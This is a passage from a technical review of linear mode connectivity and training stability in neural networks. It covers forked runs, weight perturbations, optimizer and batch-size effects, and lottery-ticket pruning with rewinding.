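Suppose gradient descent with learning rate h adjusts a single weight in a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ. If hλ is between 0 and 2, the weight moves closer to the bottom at each step. If hλ is greater than 2, the weight overshoots by more each time and climbs out. At a learning rate of 0.1, this happens when the curvature exceeds 20. Fort and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss during training and found that it exceeded 2/h during an early period. After that, the learning rate was small enough for the network to stay where it was. The matching timing makes this mechanism plausible but doesn't prove it, because real networks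 have many weights and noisy gradients, and their loss is not a perfect bowl.

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, forked ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15, using the settings of Frankle and colleagues, and measured the training error along the line between the copies throughout training. Copies forked at epoch 0 had a wide stretch of high error between them from the start. Copies forked at epoch 1 or 2 descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 further epochs a lower ridge of error rose between them and remained until the end of training. Copies forked at epoch 15 had only a small bump between them. The ridge after a fork at epoch 2 agrees better with a transition at around five epochs than with the shortest times that Fort and colleagues give.

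Singh and colleagues compare training to a descent down a mountainside with ridges at different heights. Two walkers who part on a high ridge can come down on opposite sides of the mountain, while walkers who part lower down have at most a small ridge between them. Their measurements of direction fit this analogy. The angle between the two copies' final weights, measured from the fork, was larger for early forks, and early copies settled sooner in their training on the line along which they would finally differ. The analogy doesn't explain where the ridges come from or why they lie where they do.

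The curvature of the loss can still rise between two copies that are stable in this sense. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, ResNet-20 copies from later forks had almost no rise in loss along the line between them, but the curvature did rise. The same happened with ResNet-110, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100. As the fork moved later, the rise in loss faded sooner than the rise in curvature.

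Even along a path where the loss is flat, curvature in other directions can affect where SGD moves. In a valley with a level floor and walls that get steeper along its length, SGD noise keeps knocking the weights a little way up the walls. Steeper walls push them back harder, so on average the weights drift towards the wider part. Without noise, this push disappears. The same paper demonstrates the drift on curved paths between separately trained networks. Networks placed partway along a path and kept on it moved back towards the ends, and did so faster with a higher learning rate or smaller mini-batches. For the forked copies, the only evidence is the curvature, which suggests but does not directly show that two linearly connected copies could still be unlikely to drift into each other's position.

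### What forked runs leave open about causes

A network at step 2,000 has different weights and optimizer averages than it had at step 0, and copies forked then still train on thousands of differing mini-batches. Kwok and colleagues note that earlier work left unclear whether instability comes mainly from the noise, from the state of the network when the noise arrives, or from the training procedure, including the optimizer and its settings. A barrier measured at the end of training combines the effects of all three.

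The full-length control suggests that the inherited state is responsible, but it doesn't identify which property of that state matters or when the damage occurs after an early fork. The copies might diverge during the first few steps, or many small differences might add up over several epochs. Kwok and colleagues gave their copies identical noise and found that changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier.

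Fort and colleagues found that several other measurements settle at about the same time as the barrier vanishes, including how fast the network's response to small weight changes shifts during training. This timing is weak evidence about which change causes the others, because almost everything about a network changes quickly in its first few epochs. Testing for causation would require altering one of these quantities while holding the others fixed.

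Forked runs also can't measure differences in stability once the barrier reaches zero. A network at step 3,000 and the same network at step 40,000 may both pass the test, even if one could tolerate far larger disturbances. Kwok and colleagues controlled the size of the disturbance and found that stability keeps increasing throughout training.

The single fork step in the table also averages over examples of very different difficulty. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) scored each training image by how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label a few epochs into training, averaged over several runs. They measured the barrier between forked copies separately on low-scoring (easy) and high-scoring (hard) images. The copies' final region was fixed much earlier on the easy images than on the hard ones. A network that fails the test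 at a given step may therefore already be stable on much of its data, with the remaining barrier concentrated in the hard images. This could partly explain why ImageNet networks take longer to become stable, but nobody has established that by forking them and comparing the two groups of images.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, cautions that two networks with no barrier between them may use different internal mechanisms.

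### Larger and newer models

The ImageNet networks of Frankle and colleagues are still among the largest trained from random weights for which researchers have located the stable step. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which is small by current standards. Recent studies that fork runs started from random weights often use smaller networks to save compute. *Flat oceans*, for example, trains convolutional networks and fully connected ones with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, all on MNIST. Its copies start with the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights, and they train until epoch 500.

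With larger models, researchers usually copy a network that has already been trained for a long time and then fine-tune the copies, which means training them further on a new task. Kwok and colleagues did this with vision transformers, which are image models, and with the language models BERT and OLMo, the latter of which has billions of weights. They again altered one copy instead of varying the noise. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained four branches of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about three billion weights that handles images and text, on different parts of a data set. The loss on all six lines between pairs of branches stayed at or below the chord.

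That result covers a model about a hundred times the size of ResNet-50, and its branches were trained on different examples, not just the same examples in a different order. But all four branches began from a model that had already finished its main training, which corresponds to a very late fork. The result therefore does not show when during that training such a model would first have passed the test.

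## Experiments that change the training procedure or perturb the weights

Kwok and colleagues removed all noise from the experiment. They trained a network to some step, copied it, and altered the weights of one copy once. They then trained both copies on the same mini-batches, in the same order and with the same augmentations, on hardware set to compute deterministically. Any difference between the finished networks must come from that alteration and from how training enlarged or shrank it.

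### How the weights change

The altered copy continues training from the weights

W + σ · ε,

where ε is a set of random numbers, one for each weight, and σ sets their size. Kwok and colleagues scale ε to be as large overall as the network's random starting weights, so σ = 0.01 means an alteration 1% as large as those weights.

The researchers perturbed the weights in two ways. A batch perturbation takes ε from the gradient on a freshly drawn mini-batch, which, momentum aside, amounts to one extra training step of a chosen size. A Gaussian perturbation draws ε, layer by layer, from the same normal distribution as the starting weights, so it doesn't favour the directions in which training usually moves. Both leave out the network's biases (constants added to each neuron's input) and its normalization weights, which start at fixed values. Perturbing only those parameters produced similar trends.

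The training recipe fixes the size of SGD noise, but Kwok and colleagues chose σ themselves, so they could apply much smaller or much larger disturbances.

### The lower-bound argument

Ordinary forked copies receive different mini-batches at every step after the fork. The copies of Kwok and colleagues differ by a single alteration, so they argue that the instability they measure is a lower bound on the instability of ordinary training. Let F(W, s) be the final weights that training reaches from weights W under SGD noise s, and let d measure the difference between two networks, such as the distance or the barrier. Their claim is that, on average,

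d[F(W, s), F(W + σε, s′)] ≥ d[F(W, s), F(W + σε, s)],

where s′ is a second, independent sample of noise.

Their reasoning, which is not a proof, is that small differences can grow exponentially in a deterministic process like this one and would then outweigh the random effects. If d is the squared distance, algebra shows that the left side exceeds the right by twice the covariance between the final weights of the two copies when both receive the same noise, summed over all the weights. No such formula exists for the barrier. For the squared distance, the inequality holds as long as a given noise sample tends to push both copies the same way, which is likely because they see the same images, but not guaranteed.

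Kwok and colleagues tested the barrier version of the claim directly. They repeated the forked runs of Frankle and colleagues with a ResNet-20 and compared them with copies that differed by a single batch perturbation. The perturbation was the size of a typical difference between two SGD steps at that point in training, so the altered copy in effect took one different step and then rejoined the common sequence. As expected, barriers were lower between copies with a single difference than between copies with continuing differences.

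If one small alteration produces a barrier between the trained copies, ordinary training from that point is unstable too. Ordinary training could still be unstable when the alteration produces no barrier, because thousands of differing mini-batches are a larger disturbance than one small alteration.

### Size and timing of the alteration

The main experiments used ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 25,000 steps of 128 images, or about 64 epochs. The learning rate rose to 0.1 over the first 2% of training and then fell steadily. The networks reached about 89% test accuracy.

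Altering the random starting weights by 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier in the training loss. Kwok and colleagues then altered fewer and fewer weights, and a change of the same relative size to just one of the roughly one million weights in their ResNet-20 (the standard version has 274,000) still produced a barrier. They reduced the number of altered weights instead of lowering σ further because rounding errors artificially raised the barriers at the smallest scales.

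A change to one weight is much smaller than the differences that graphics processors introduce between runs when they can add numbers in varying order. Two runs with the same starting weights and data order may therefore end in different regions unless the researcher also makes the hardware deterministic.

The same alterations did far less damage at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training. By then the network had seen 16,000 images, less than a third of an epoch, and the learning rate was still rising. Halfway through training, only alterations of about 10% produced any barrier.

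These results partly answer the question of when the damage occurs, which forked runs left open. A difference only at the very start of training is enough to separate two copies, even if every later mini-batch is identical. A network can withstand a tiny perturbation much earlier in training than it can withstand ordinary SGD noise, which the ResNet-20 of Frankle and colleagues first withstood at step 2,000 of 63,000. The training recipes differ, so the two steps are only roughly comparable.

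*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a separate experiment with nearly the same design. Two networks shared their starting weights and SGD noise, and one received a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ during training. Early perturbations again led to barriers and to networks that behaved differently, and the sensitivity decreased as training went on.

The direction of the perturbation mattered only later in training. At the starting weights, both batch and Gaussian perturbations led to high barriers, so Kwok and colleagues attribute early instability to the state of the network. Later, networks tolerated Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size. A network that is stable under SGD noise may therefore respond differently to other perturbations. The early barriers also seem to reflect real differences between the copies, since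 reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's did not lower the barriers, and the copies' internal representations differed.

### How the gap between the copies grows

A simple approximation predicts the exponential growth that the name "butterfly effect" suggests. In the bowl-shaped loss that Fort and colleagues used to explain early instability, each step of gradient descent multiplies a single weight by 1 − hλ, where h is the learning rate and λ the curvature. A small gap between two copies is multiplied by the same factor. With h = 0.1 and λ = 21, the factor is −1.1, so the gap flips sign and grows by 10% at every step. After 100 steps, a gap of 0.0001 has become about 1.4. The gap also grows if the loss curves downwards, as at the top of a hill. With λ = −1, the factor is 1.1. For a full network, the approximation implies that the distance between the copies is at most the size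 of the alteration times a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Kwok and colleagues tracked the distance and the barrier throughout training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves for different sizes of alteration were also so similar that the researchers averaged them, whereas the approximation implies a gap proportional to the size of the alteration. They don't offer an alternative explanation for the rate of growth. The approximation is valid only while the copies are close enough to have almost the same curvature, so it may describe little beyond a brief early period of training.

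Other researchers do find exponential separation. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) measured how fast neighbouring copies move apart under gradient descent, and found that exponential curves fitted the growth well once the learning rate was high enough. The networks reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest epochs at learning rates close to the one where this sensitivity became general. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) trained a small network on two classes of CIFAR-10. At moderate learning rates, the size and curvature of the final solution changed smoothly with the learning rate, but at higher ones, tiny changes in the learning rate gave erratic results. Neither study measured barriers, but both suggest that whether copies separate exponentially depends on the learning rate. Kwok and colleagues used a single peak rate in the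 experiment where they tracked growth.

In the ResNet experiments, the barrier at the end of training rose roughly exponentially with the distance between the copies. This pattern did not hold for fine-tuned language models. An exponential relation would help explain why, in the forked runs of Frankle and colleagues, the barrier vanished quite abruptly while the distance shrank gradually.

### Optimizer and learning rate

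Altıntaş and colleagues had already varied the training procedure in 2023, giving the two copies independent SGD noise. They started with linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. Such a network computes the same kind of function as a single matrix, so adding layers changes how the weights are arranged but not which functions the network can compute. They trained these networks on MNIST for 200 epochs. The table gives the test-error barrier, in percentage points, for copies that shared only their starting weights and trained with mini-batches of 1,024 images.

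| Layers | SGD, rate 0.1 | SGD, rate 0.01 | Adam, rate 0.005 | Adam, rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 47.74 | 0.07 |
| 8 | training failed to settle | 0.06 | 68.22 | 73.78 |

Training the one-layer network is a convex problem, so its near-zero barriers are expected. With SGD, the deeper networks also stayed connected, up to eight layers at the lower learning rate. With Adam at the higher rate, the barrier reached almost 48 points at four layers, although the copies classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly. Lowering Adam's rate kept the four-layer network connected but not the eight-layer one.

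Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the difference between Adam and SGD to Adam's separate step size for each weight. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the same learning rate produces different step sizes in the two optimizers. An SGD step shrinks with the gradient, while Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient and keeps moving each weight by roughly the learning rate. Part of the effect could come from Adam's larger movements early in training.

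Kwok and colleagues found the same ordering in ResNet-20. Training with AdamW, at a learning rate of 0.003 and without weight decay, left the copies further apart and with much larger barriers than SGD did. The axes of their barrier plots run to about 4 for SGD and about 20 for AdamW. Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so barriers far above that mean the interpolated networks made confident wrong predictions. They suggest that the noise in SGD steers networks away from sharply curved regions, but they did not test this.

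Two different optimizers can also lead to separate regions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) studies AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole. For narrow networks, it constructs a case in which the zero-loss solutions form disconnected pieces, like the two curves of the two-weight network, and proves that the optimizers settle in different pieces. Every path between their solutions, straight or curved, must then cross a barrier. The proof shows that this can happen but gives less information about how often it does in practice.

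### Warm-up

Many training recipes start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually, which is called warm-up. Altıntaş and colleagues tested it on the network with one hidden layer that had stayed connected under SGD. With Adam at the higher rate, the test-error barrier was 2.9 points, and warm-up over the first 10 of 200 epochs cut it to 0.2 points. Gradient clipping, which limits the length of any single step, also helped keep copies connected.

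The large improvement from such a short intervention suggests that the early steps determine much of the outcome. It also fits the mechanism Fort and colleagues proposed, in which large steps early in training move a network out of a sharply curved basin.

Lengthening the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training also made ResNet-20 more stable in experiments by Kwok and colleagues. Barriers still appeared when they altered the weights at the very start, so a longer warm-up evidently shortens or weakens the sensitive period without removing it.

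### Depth, width and shared weights

Depth did little harm to linear networks under SGD, but it mattered in nonlinear ones. Altıntaş and colleagues used an activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope p. The network is linear at p = 1 and uses ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, at p = 0. In deep networks the barrier grew as p fell towards 0, while networks with one hidden layer stayed connected at every p.

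Kwok and colleagues compared ResNet-20 with a shallower, wider ResNet-8 that had a similar number of weights. The ResNet-8 was the most stable of all the recipes and designs they tried. They suggest that very wide networks behave during training almost as if their outputs were linear in the weights, which would make the problem close to convex. Because they changed depth and width together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Combining the wide network with the longer warm-up improved stability further, but perturbing the starting weights still produced barriers.

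In the networks of Altıntaş and colleagues, sharing weights between positions in an image raised the barrier. Sharing cut the number of weights from 0.48 million to 0.09 million, but this does not seem to explain the higher barrier, because restricting the neurons to patches had already cut the number from 25.26 million to 0.48 million without breaking the connection. A single attention layer, the main component of transformers, also shares weights between positions, and its copies were less well connected. At a learning rate of 0.001 they were connected again, so the effect of sharing depends on the learning rate.

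Harder data also raised the barrier, but the networks learned that data poorly. Fully connected networks reached about 98% test accuracy on MNIST, 54% to 59% on CIFAR-10, 14% to 27% on CIFAR-100, and at most 8% on the reduced version of ImageNet. On the hardest data, the copies had learned so little that even a barrier divided by accuracy may not be a good guide to how more accurate networks behave.

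### Disagreement over batch size and weight decay

Altıntaş and colleagues report that batch size and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, had no significant effect on their results. Kwok and colleagues report effects for both, but in conflicting directions. In the main text and on their conference poster, they write that larger mini-batches make training more stable and that weight decay makes it less stable. In the appendix, they report the opposite, that larger mini-batches gave higher barriers and weight decay gave slightly more stability, especially just after the start of training.

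The effects are probably modest whichever account is right. In the plots of Kwok and colleagues, the axes run to about 3 for the larger mini-batches and for weight decay, compared with about 4 for the standard recipe and 20 for AdamW.

The confusion about weight decay may come from the baseline. The main text lists "no weight decay" as a change to the standard recipe, which implies that the standard recipe used it. In the table of settings, the standard recipe has no weight decay, and the change is to add it. If the baseline changed while the researchers were writing the paper, one of the two accounts could have the comparison backwards. This is a guess, and it would not explain the reversal for batch size.

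Batch size could plausibly act in either direction. An established estimate of the amount of noise in SGD is

g = h(N/B − 1),

where h is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the number in each mini-batch. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* uses this formula to explain why large mini-batches and low learning rates keep copies together. With 25,000 examples and a rate of 0.001, the noise falls from 0.78 for mini-batches of 32 to 0.023 for mini-batches of 1,024. When two copies receive different mini-batches, larger ones make their gradients more alike.

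That mechanism can't operate in the design of Kwok and colleagues, because their copies receive the same mini-batches at every batch size. Batch size can therefore matter only by changing the path that training takes. They trained for 10,000 steps with mini-batches of 512 and 25,000 steps with mini-batches of 128, so the copies have fewer steps to separate when the mini-batches are larger. But they cite earlier evidence that large mini-batches lead to more sharply curved solutions, which could raise the barrier. The net effect may depend on details of the training recipe.

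A simpler possible explanation for the earlier study's null result is that most of the networks Altıntaş and colleagues trained with SGD were already connected, with barriers near 0.1 points or less, so larger mini-batches could reduce the barriers very little. Batch size could matter where a barrier did exist. For a two-layer linear network trained with Adam at the higher learning rate, the barrier was 1.30 points with mini-batches of 1,024 and 0.11 points with mini-batches of 30,000. Kwok and colleagues cite the 2023 study as evidence that larger mini-batches help, which this comparison supports better than the study's overall conclusion does.

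### Different examples with the same noise

Two training runs can differ in their examples as well as in the order of their data. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts* randomly splits a training set into two disjoint halves and trains one copy on each half from the same starting weights. It holds the order fixed, so each position in a mini-batch has the same kind of image for both copies, such as a cat, but a different photograph.

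With mini-batches of 32, barriers and large drops in accuracy appeared between the copies of nearly all the deeper networks. Networks with one hidden layer stayed connected, and their mixtures lost at most about 5% in accuracy. The study describes the difference between the halves as a covariate shift, meaning a change in the distribution of images. Since the split was random, the two halves should have nearly the same distribution. A better interpretation is that a different sample of images is enough to separate deep networks.

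For ResNets trained on the two halves of MNIST, increasing the mini-batch size or lowering the learning rate progressively reduced the barrier until the copies were connected. Deeper ResNets needed larger changes to both. This agrees with the noise formula if training on different examples is treated as another source of gradient noise.

In another experiment, one copy trained on 20% of the images from the first five classes and 80% from the other five, while the other copy trained on the remaining images. The two copies also received their data in different orders. VGG-11 stayed connected, but deeper VGG networks and ResNets did not. The ResNets had stayed connected when they trained on balanced halves in different orders, so the class imbalance must have separated them. The study suggests that their skip connections, which carry early signals directly to later layers, preserve more of the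 features that differ between the halves.

Fully connected networks trained on images centred around zero ended in the same region, but barriers appeared when the pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Adding batch normalization removed the barriers. They probably appeared because all-positive inputs, combined with negative weights and ReLU, set many neurons' outputs to zero. The lost information may make the network's representations of the two halves less similar.

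A low loss barrier did not always mean that the mixtures performed well. In one test on satellite images, each copy was trained on a different band of the light spectrum. The loss barriers were very small, but the mixtures' average precision, a measure of how well they ranked the right labels, fell by as much as 15%. The drop was largest for bands that were far apart.

### Brief changes to weight decay

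Lin and Wang temporarily changed the training procedure to test whether a disturbance alters where a run ends or only how fast it gets there. Their networks showed grokking, meaning that after fitting the training examples, they performed no better than chance on new ones for thousands of epochs and then improved quickly. The networks processed the whole training set at every step, so data order added no SGD noise. At many points during the plateau, Lin and Wang raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs and then restored it. They then measured the test-loss barrier between each altered run and the unaltered one at 95% test accuracy.

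In one run on a task of classifying whether two numbers have the same parity, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy near epoch 9,600. Pulses temporarily raised or lowered the weight decay from its normal value of 5.0 by at most 0.25. Pulses before about epoch 5,000 had no systematic effect on when test accuracy improved. From roughly epochs 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, larger increases consistently made the improvement come earlier, and larger decreases made it come later. The barrier between the runs with and without a pulse fell sharply at around the same time.

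After that point, a pulse could still change the timing of the improvement by an amount that depended on its strength, even when the barrier was close to zero. Such a pulse would count as harmless under the interpolation test because both runs reach the same region, even though they improve at different times. On a modular addition task, the barriers were low well before the orderly timing appeared, so the two changes need not happen together.

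Late pulses, like late forks, leave less time for runs to drift apart. To address this, Lin and Wang compared pulses that began only 500 epochs apart and followed both sets of runs for several thousand epochs. The runs moved in visibly different directions after the earlier pulses but followed largely overlapping paths after the later ones. The comparison used three runs and a two-dimensional projection of the weight updates. In the same task, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value throughout the plateau, so gradual shrinking is an unlikely cause of the change in how the runs responded to pulses.

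The selection of runs limits how far the result extends. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on the odd-and-even task, and 105 had a long plateau followed by a clean, rapid improvement. They analysed the first 30 of these. For a second task, 24 of 508 qualified. They analysed all 16 modular addition runs, which were particularly consistent with one another.

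## Pruned networks and the lottery ticket hypothesis

A heavily pruned network usually trains poorly from scratch, but in 2019 Frankle and Carbin found exceptions among small image classifiers. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy, in no more training steps, when trained alone from its original starting weights. They called such subnetworks winning tickets because their random starting weights happened to suit them.

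Frankle and colleagues used the interpolation test to investigate why their method for finding tickets worked on small networks but failed on larger ones.

### Iterative magnitude pruning and rewinding

The method is iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the full network random starting weights, train it for k steps and save the weights.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
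4. Reset the surviving weights to the values saved at step k.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network until it is sparse enough.

Deleting a weight means fixing it at zero, and the mask records which weights are kept. Suppose one weight starts at 0.05 and ends at 0.9, while another starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.01. The first is kept and reset to 0.05, and the second is fixed at zero. The mask therefore depends on the weights' values at the end of training, but the weights that are kept return to their initial values.

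Each round leaves 80% of the remaining weights, so 8 rounds leave 16.8% of the original weights and 19 rounds leave about 1.4%. Every round requires a full training run, so Frankle and colleagues saved compute by pruning the two ImageNet networks to their final sparsity in a single round.

Resetting the weights in this way is called rewinding. Frankle and Carbin always rewound to step 0, and on LeNet the pruned networks matched the full one. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, this worked only with a lower learning rate or a long warm-up. Other researchers then found that on larger networks with standard settings, the method did no better than deleting weights at random.

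### Pruned networks at step 0

Frankle and colleagues ran the interpolation test on each pruned network, making the copies after rewinding. The pruned weights are zero in both copies, so every interpolated network is equally sparse. They tested each network at the highest sparsity for which at least one rewinding step had produced a matching subnetwork.

They also ran two controls at the same sparsity. One deleted weights at random, and the other kept the mask from magnitude pruning but drew new random starting weights. The table gives test accuracy in percent after rewinding to step 0.

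| Network | Full | Magnitude pruning | Random pruning | Same mask, new weights | Magnitude-pruned network stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 | Yes |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.8 | No |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate | 88.8 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 84.7 | Yes |
| ResNet-20, warm-up | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 | Yes |
| VGG-16 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 | No |
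| VGG-16, low learning rate | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 90.2 | Yes |
| VGG-16, warm-up | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | Yes |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 73.4 | No |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 75.5 | No |

The five stable networks match the full network, while the four unstable ones lose between 2.4 and 3.2 points. In those four cases, magnitude pruning never beat the better of the two controls by more than 0.3 points. Frankle and Carbin had chosen the low learning rates and the warm-up only to make pruning work, but the same changes also made the pruned networks stable.

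A pruned network can match the full network's accuracy because the full network got worse. The low learning rate lowered the full ResNet-20's accuracy by almost 3 points. The pruned version reached 89.0%, hardly better than the 88.5% of the pruned network that counted as a failure under standard settings, though it had only half as many weights as that network. The comparison is more convincing for VGG-16, where warm-up raised the pruned network's accuracy from 90.9% to 93.2% with 1.5% of the weights left in both cases.

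Nearly all the controls were unstable, with error on the line between copies close to that of random guessing. The exceptions were the LeNet controls, whose error rose only slightly along the line, but they were 0.8 to 1.6 points less accurate than the full network.

### Rewinding to a later step

Unpruned networks become stable after some training, so Frankle and colleagues tried rewinding to later steps. The pruned ResNet-20 became stable at step 500 and the pruned VGG-16 at step 1,000, 0.8% and 1.6% of the way through training. The pruned ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 became stable at epochs 5 and 6, compared with epochs 18 and 28 for the unpruned versions. The pruned VGG-16 became stable little or no earlier than the unpruned network, which also did so at about step 1,000.

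The subnetworks recovered their accuracy at almost the same rewinding steps at which they became stable. Once stable, the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks reached zero training error, which they could not do when rewound to step 0. Their lower accuracy when rewound that early was therefore at least partly a failure to fit the training images, not just a failure to generalize.

Both controls remained less accurate at every rewinding step, and they remained unstable except on LeNet, where they were again stable. Weights from a slightly later point in training are therefore not enough to make a pruned network train well without a suitable mask.

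Pruned networks differed from unpruned ones in two ways. In unpruned networks, the distance between the trained copies shrank gradually as the fork moved later, but in pruned networks it fell at the same time as the instability and then settled at 25% to 45% of the distance the network travels in training. For the pruned VGG-16 rewound to step 1,000, a barrier also rose between the copies early in training and then faded to zero by the end. Copies can thus become disconnected and then connected again, which testing only at the end of training would miss.

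After 500 training steps, a network's weights are no longer a random initialization, so Frankle and colleagues call these subnetworks "matching" rather than winning tickets. Their results don't support the original hypothesis for ResNet-50, but they don't refute it, because a matching subnetwork might exist at step 0 that magnitude pruning can't find.

### Three ranges of sparsity

For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment at many sparsities. With their 0.2-point margin for matching, they found three ranges.

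| Weights left in ResNet-20 | Weights left in VGG-16 | Which subnetworks can match |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | More than 16.8% | Randomly pruned and magnitude-pruned |
| 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% | Magnitude-pruned only |
| Less than 13.4% | Less than 1.2% | Neither |

Subnetworks become stable and matching at about the same rewinding step only in part of the middle range, when 51.2% to 13.4% of the weights remain in ResNet-20 and 6.9% to 1.5% remain in VGG-16. When more weights remain, the two steps differ. When less than 13.4% remain in ResNet-20 or less than 1.2% in VGG-16, the subnetworks never match, although their error still falls when they become stable.

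As Frankle and colleagues deleted more weights by magnitude, the step at which the subnetworks became stable first moved earlier in training, then levelled off, and eventually moved later again. When they deleted weights at random instead, that step only moved later, until the subnetworks were unstable at every rewinding step.

For ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the evidence linking stability to accuracy comes from only one sparsity each, because there was not enough compute to test more.

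### Whether instability causes the loss of accuracy

Instability alone does not lower accuracy, since the unpruned ResNet-20 used as the accuracy benchmark for the pruned versions is also unstable at step 0. The LeNet controls show that stability does not guarantee accuracy either.

Instability may plausibly reduce accuracy, but mainly in very sparse networks. Each mask comes from the region where one training run ended. If the next run starts from the rewound weights and ends in a different region, the mask may have removed weights that matter there. This would do little harm while most of the weights remain, because a large network has many good solutions, but it could do a lot of harm when few remain. That would explain why stability and matching the full network's accuracy coincide only at high sparsity.

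Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this idea by interpolating between the trained networks from successive pruning rounds. These networks have different masks, whereas the copies that Frankle and colleagues compared share one. They used ResNet-20, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and required the barrier to be smaller than the usual variation between training runs, a stricter standard than the 2-point threshold. At high sparsity, successive networks were connected if and only if both matched the full network. When they rewound to step 0 or to too early a step, successive networks neither matched the full network nor connected to each other.

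They describe the mask geometrically. Deleting weights moves the network onto a flat slice of weight space where those weights are zero. In early rounds of pruning, the network performs as well immediately after deletion as it did before. In later rounds, deletion pushes it out of the low-error region, but retraining on the slice brings it back. Pruning fails when retraining can no longer do this. On this account, the mask encodes a slice that still passes through the low-error region of the previous network.

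Training must also recover from the change that pruning makes to the rewound weights. Paul and colleagues gave the rewound network a random change of the same size and then trained it. Wherever pruning succeeded, the randomly altered network also ended up connected to the unaltered one. A network that can recover from a random change of that size early in training can also recover from pruning.

The first round is an exception, but it is consistent with the limited claim. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a small barrier separated the full network from the first pruned network, although both were equally accurate. The full network was not yet stable at the rewinding step, but the pruned network, which kept 80% of the weights, could still find another good solution. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) reports a similar pattern for ResNet-20 trained with mini-batches of 2,048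 images, where successive networks were connected at medium sparsity but not at very low or very high sparsity.

Networks from successive rounds can be connected without all the networks being connected to one another. On ImageNet, no barrier separated any matching network from the next, but there was a barrier between the earliest and the sparsest of them. The low-error region bends, like the curve of solutions in the two-weight network.

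### Why pruning has to be gradual

Paul and colleagues also estimated how many weights one round can safely delete. They treat the loss around a trained network as a bowl with curvature λᵢ in direction i. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the weights can move a distance

rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

from the bottom in that direction. Suppose pruning moves the network a distance R, and D weights remain before the round. Treating the slice as a random one, the network can still reach a good solution if the fraction f of weights deleted satisfies, approximately,

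f < (1/D) · Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

If the curvature is the same in every direction and r equals R, the limit is 50%. If the curvature is four times as high and R is unchanged, r halves and the limit falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

The measured loss curved more sharply as the networks became sparser, so the limit on how much could be deleted at once tightened with each round. The formula predicted well when random deletion would stop working. Magnitude pruning sometimes succeeded slightly beyond the limit, because the smallest weights tended to lie in flatter directions than randomly chosen ones. Using the measured loss to choose how much to delete each time, Paul and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to the usual final sparsity in 7 rounds instead of 11.

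### Tickets return to the solution they came from

In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) asked why lottery tickets train well when other sparse networks don't. They pruned a network gradually during a single run, applied the resulting mask to the weights from early in training (or to the initial weights, for a small network on MNIST), and trained again. The tickets did not begin with unusually large gradients, so easier early progress could not explain their success.

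The tickets started closer to the pruned network than networks with the same mask and new random weights did, and they went back to it during training. A ResNet-50 ticket with 80% of its weights deleted ended at a distance of 39 from the pruned network, compared with 216 for the randomly started network. The trained ticket had no barrier between it and the pruned network, but the randomly started network did. The ticket reached 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the pruned network, and the randomly started network reached 71.2%.

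Because the tickets return to the same solution, combining their predictions improves accuracy only slightly. Combining five ResNet-50 tickets raised accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 2.9 points for five randomly initialized networks.

This suggests that stability and accuracy have a common cause. If the rewound weights and the mask lead training back to a known good solution, two copies will end up together, and both will be accurate. The interpolation test would then detect that training had returned to that solution, and instability itself would not be what makes a failed ticket inaccurate.

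### An experiment that changes stability

McDermott and Parhi (2025), in *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, came closer to testing causation by deliberately producing stable subnetworks. Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few artificial images per class, here between 1 and 50. They ran iterative magnitude pruning on these images, rewound the weights to step 0 each time, and then trained the subnetwork on the real data.

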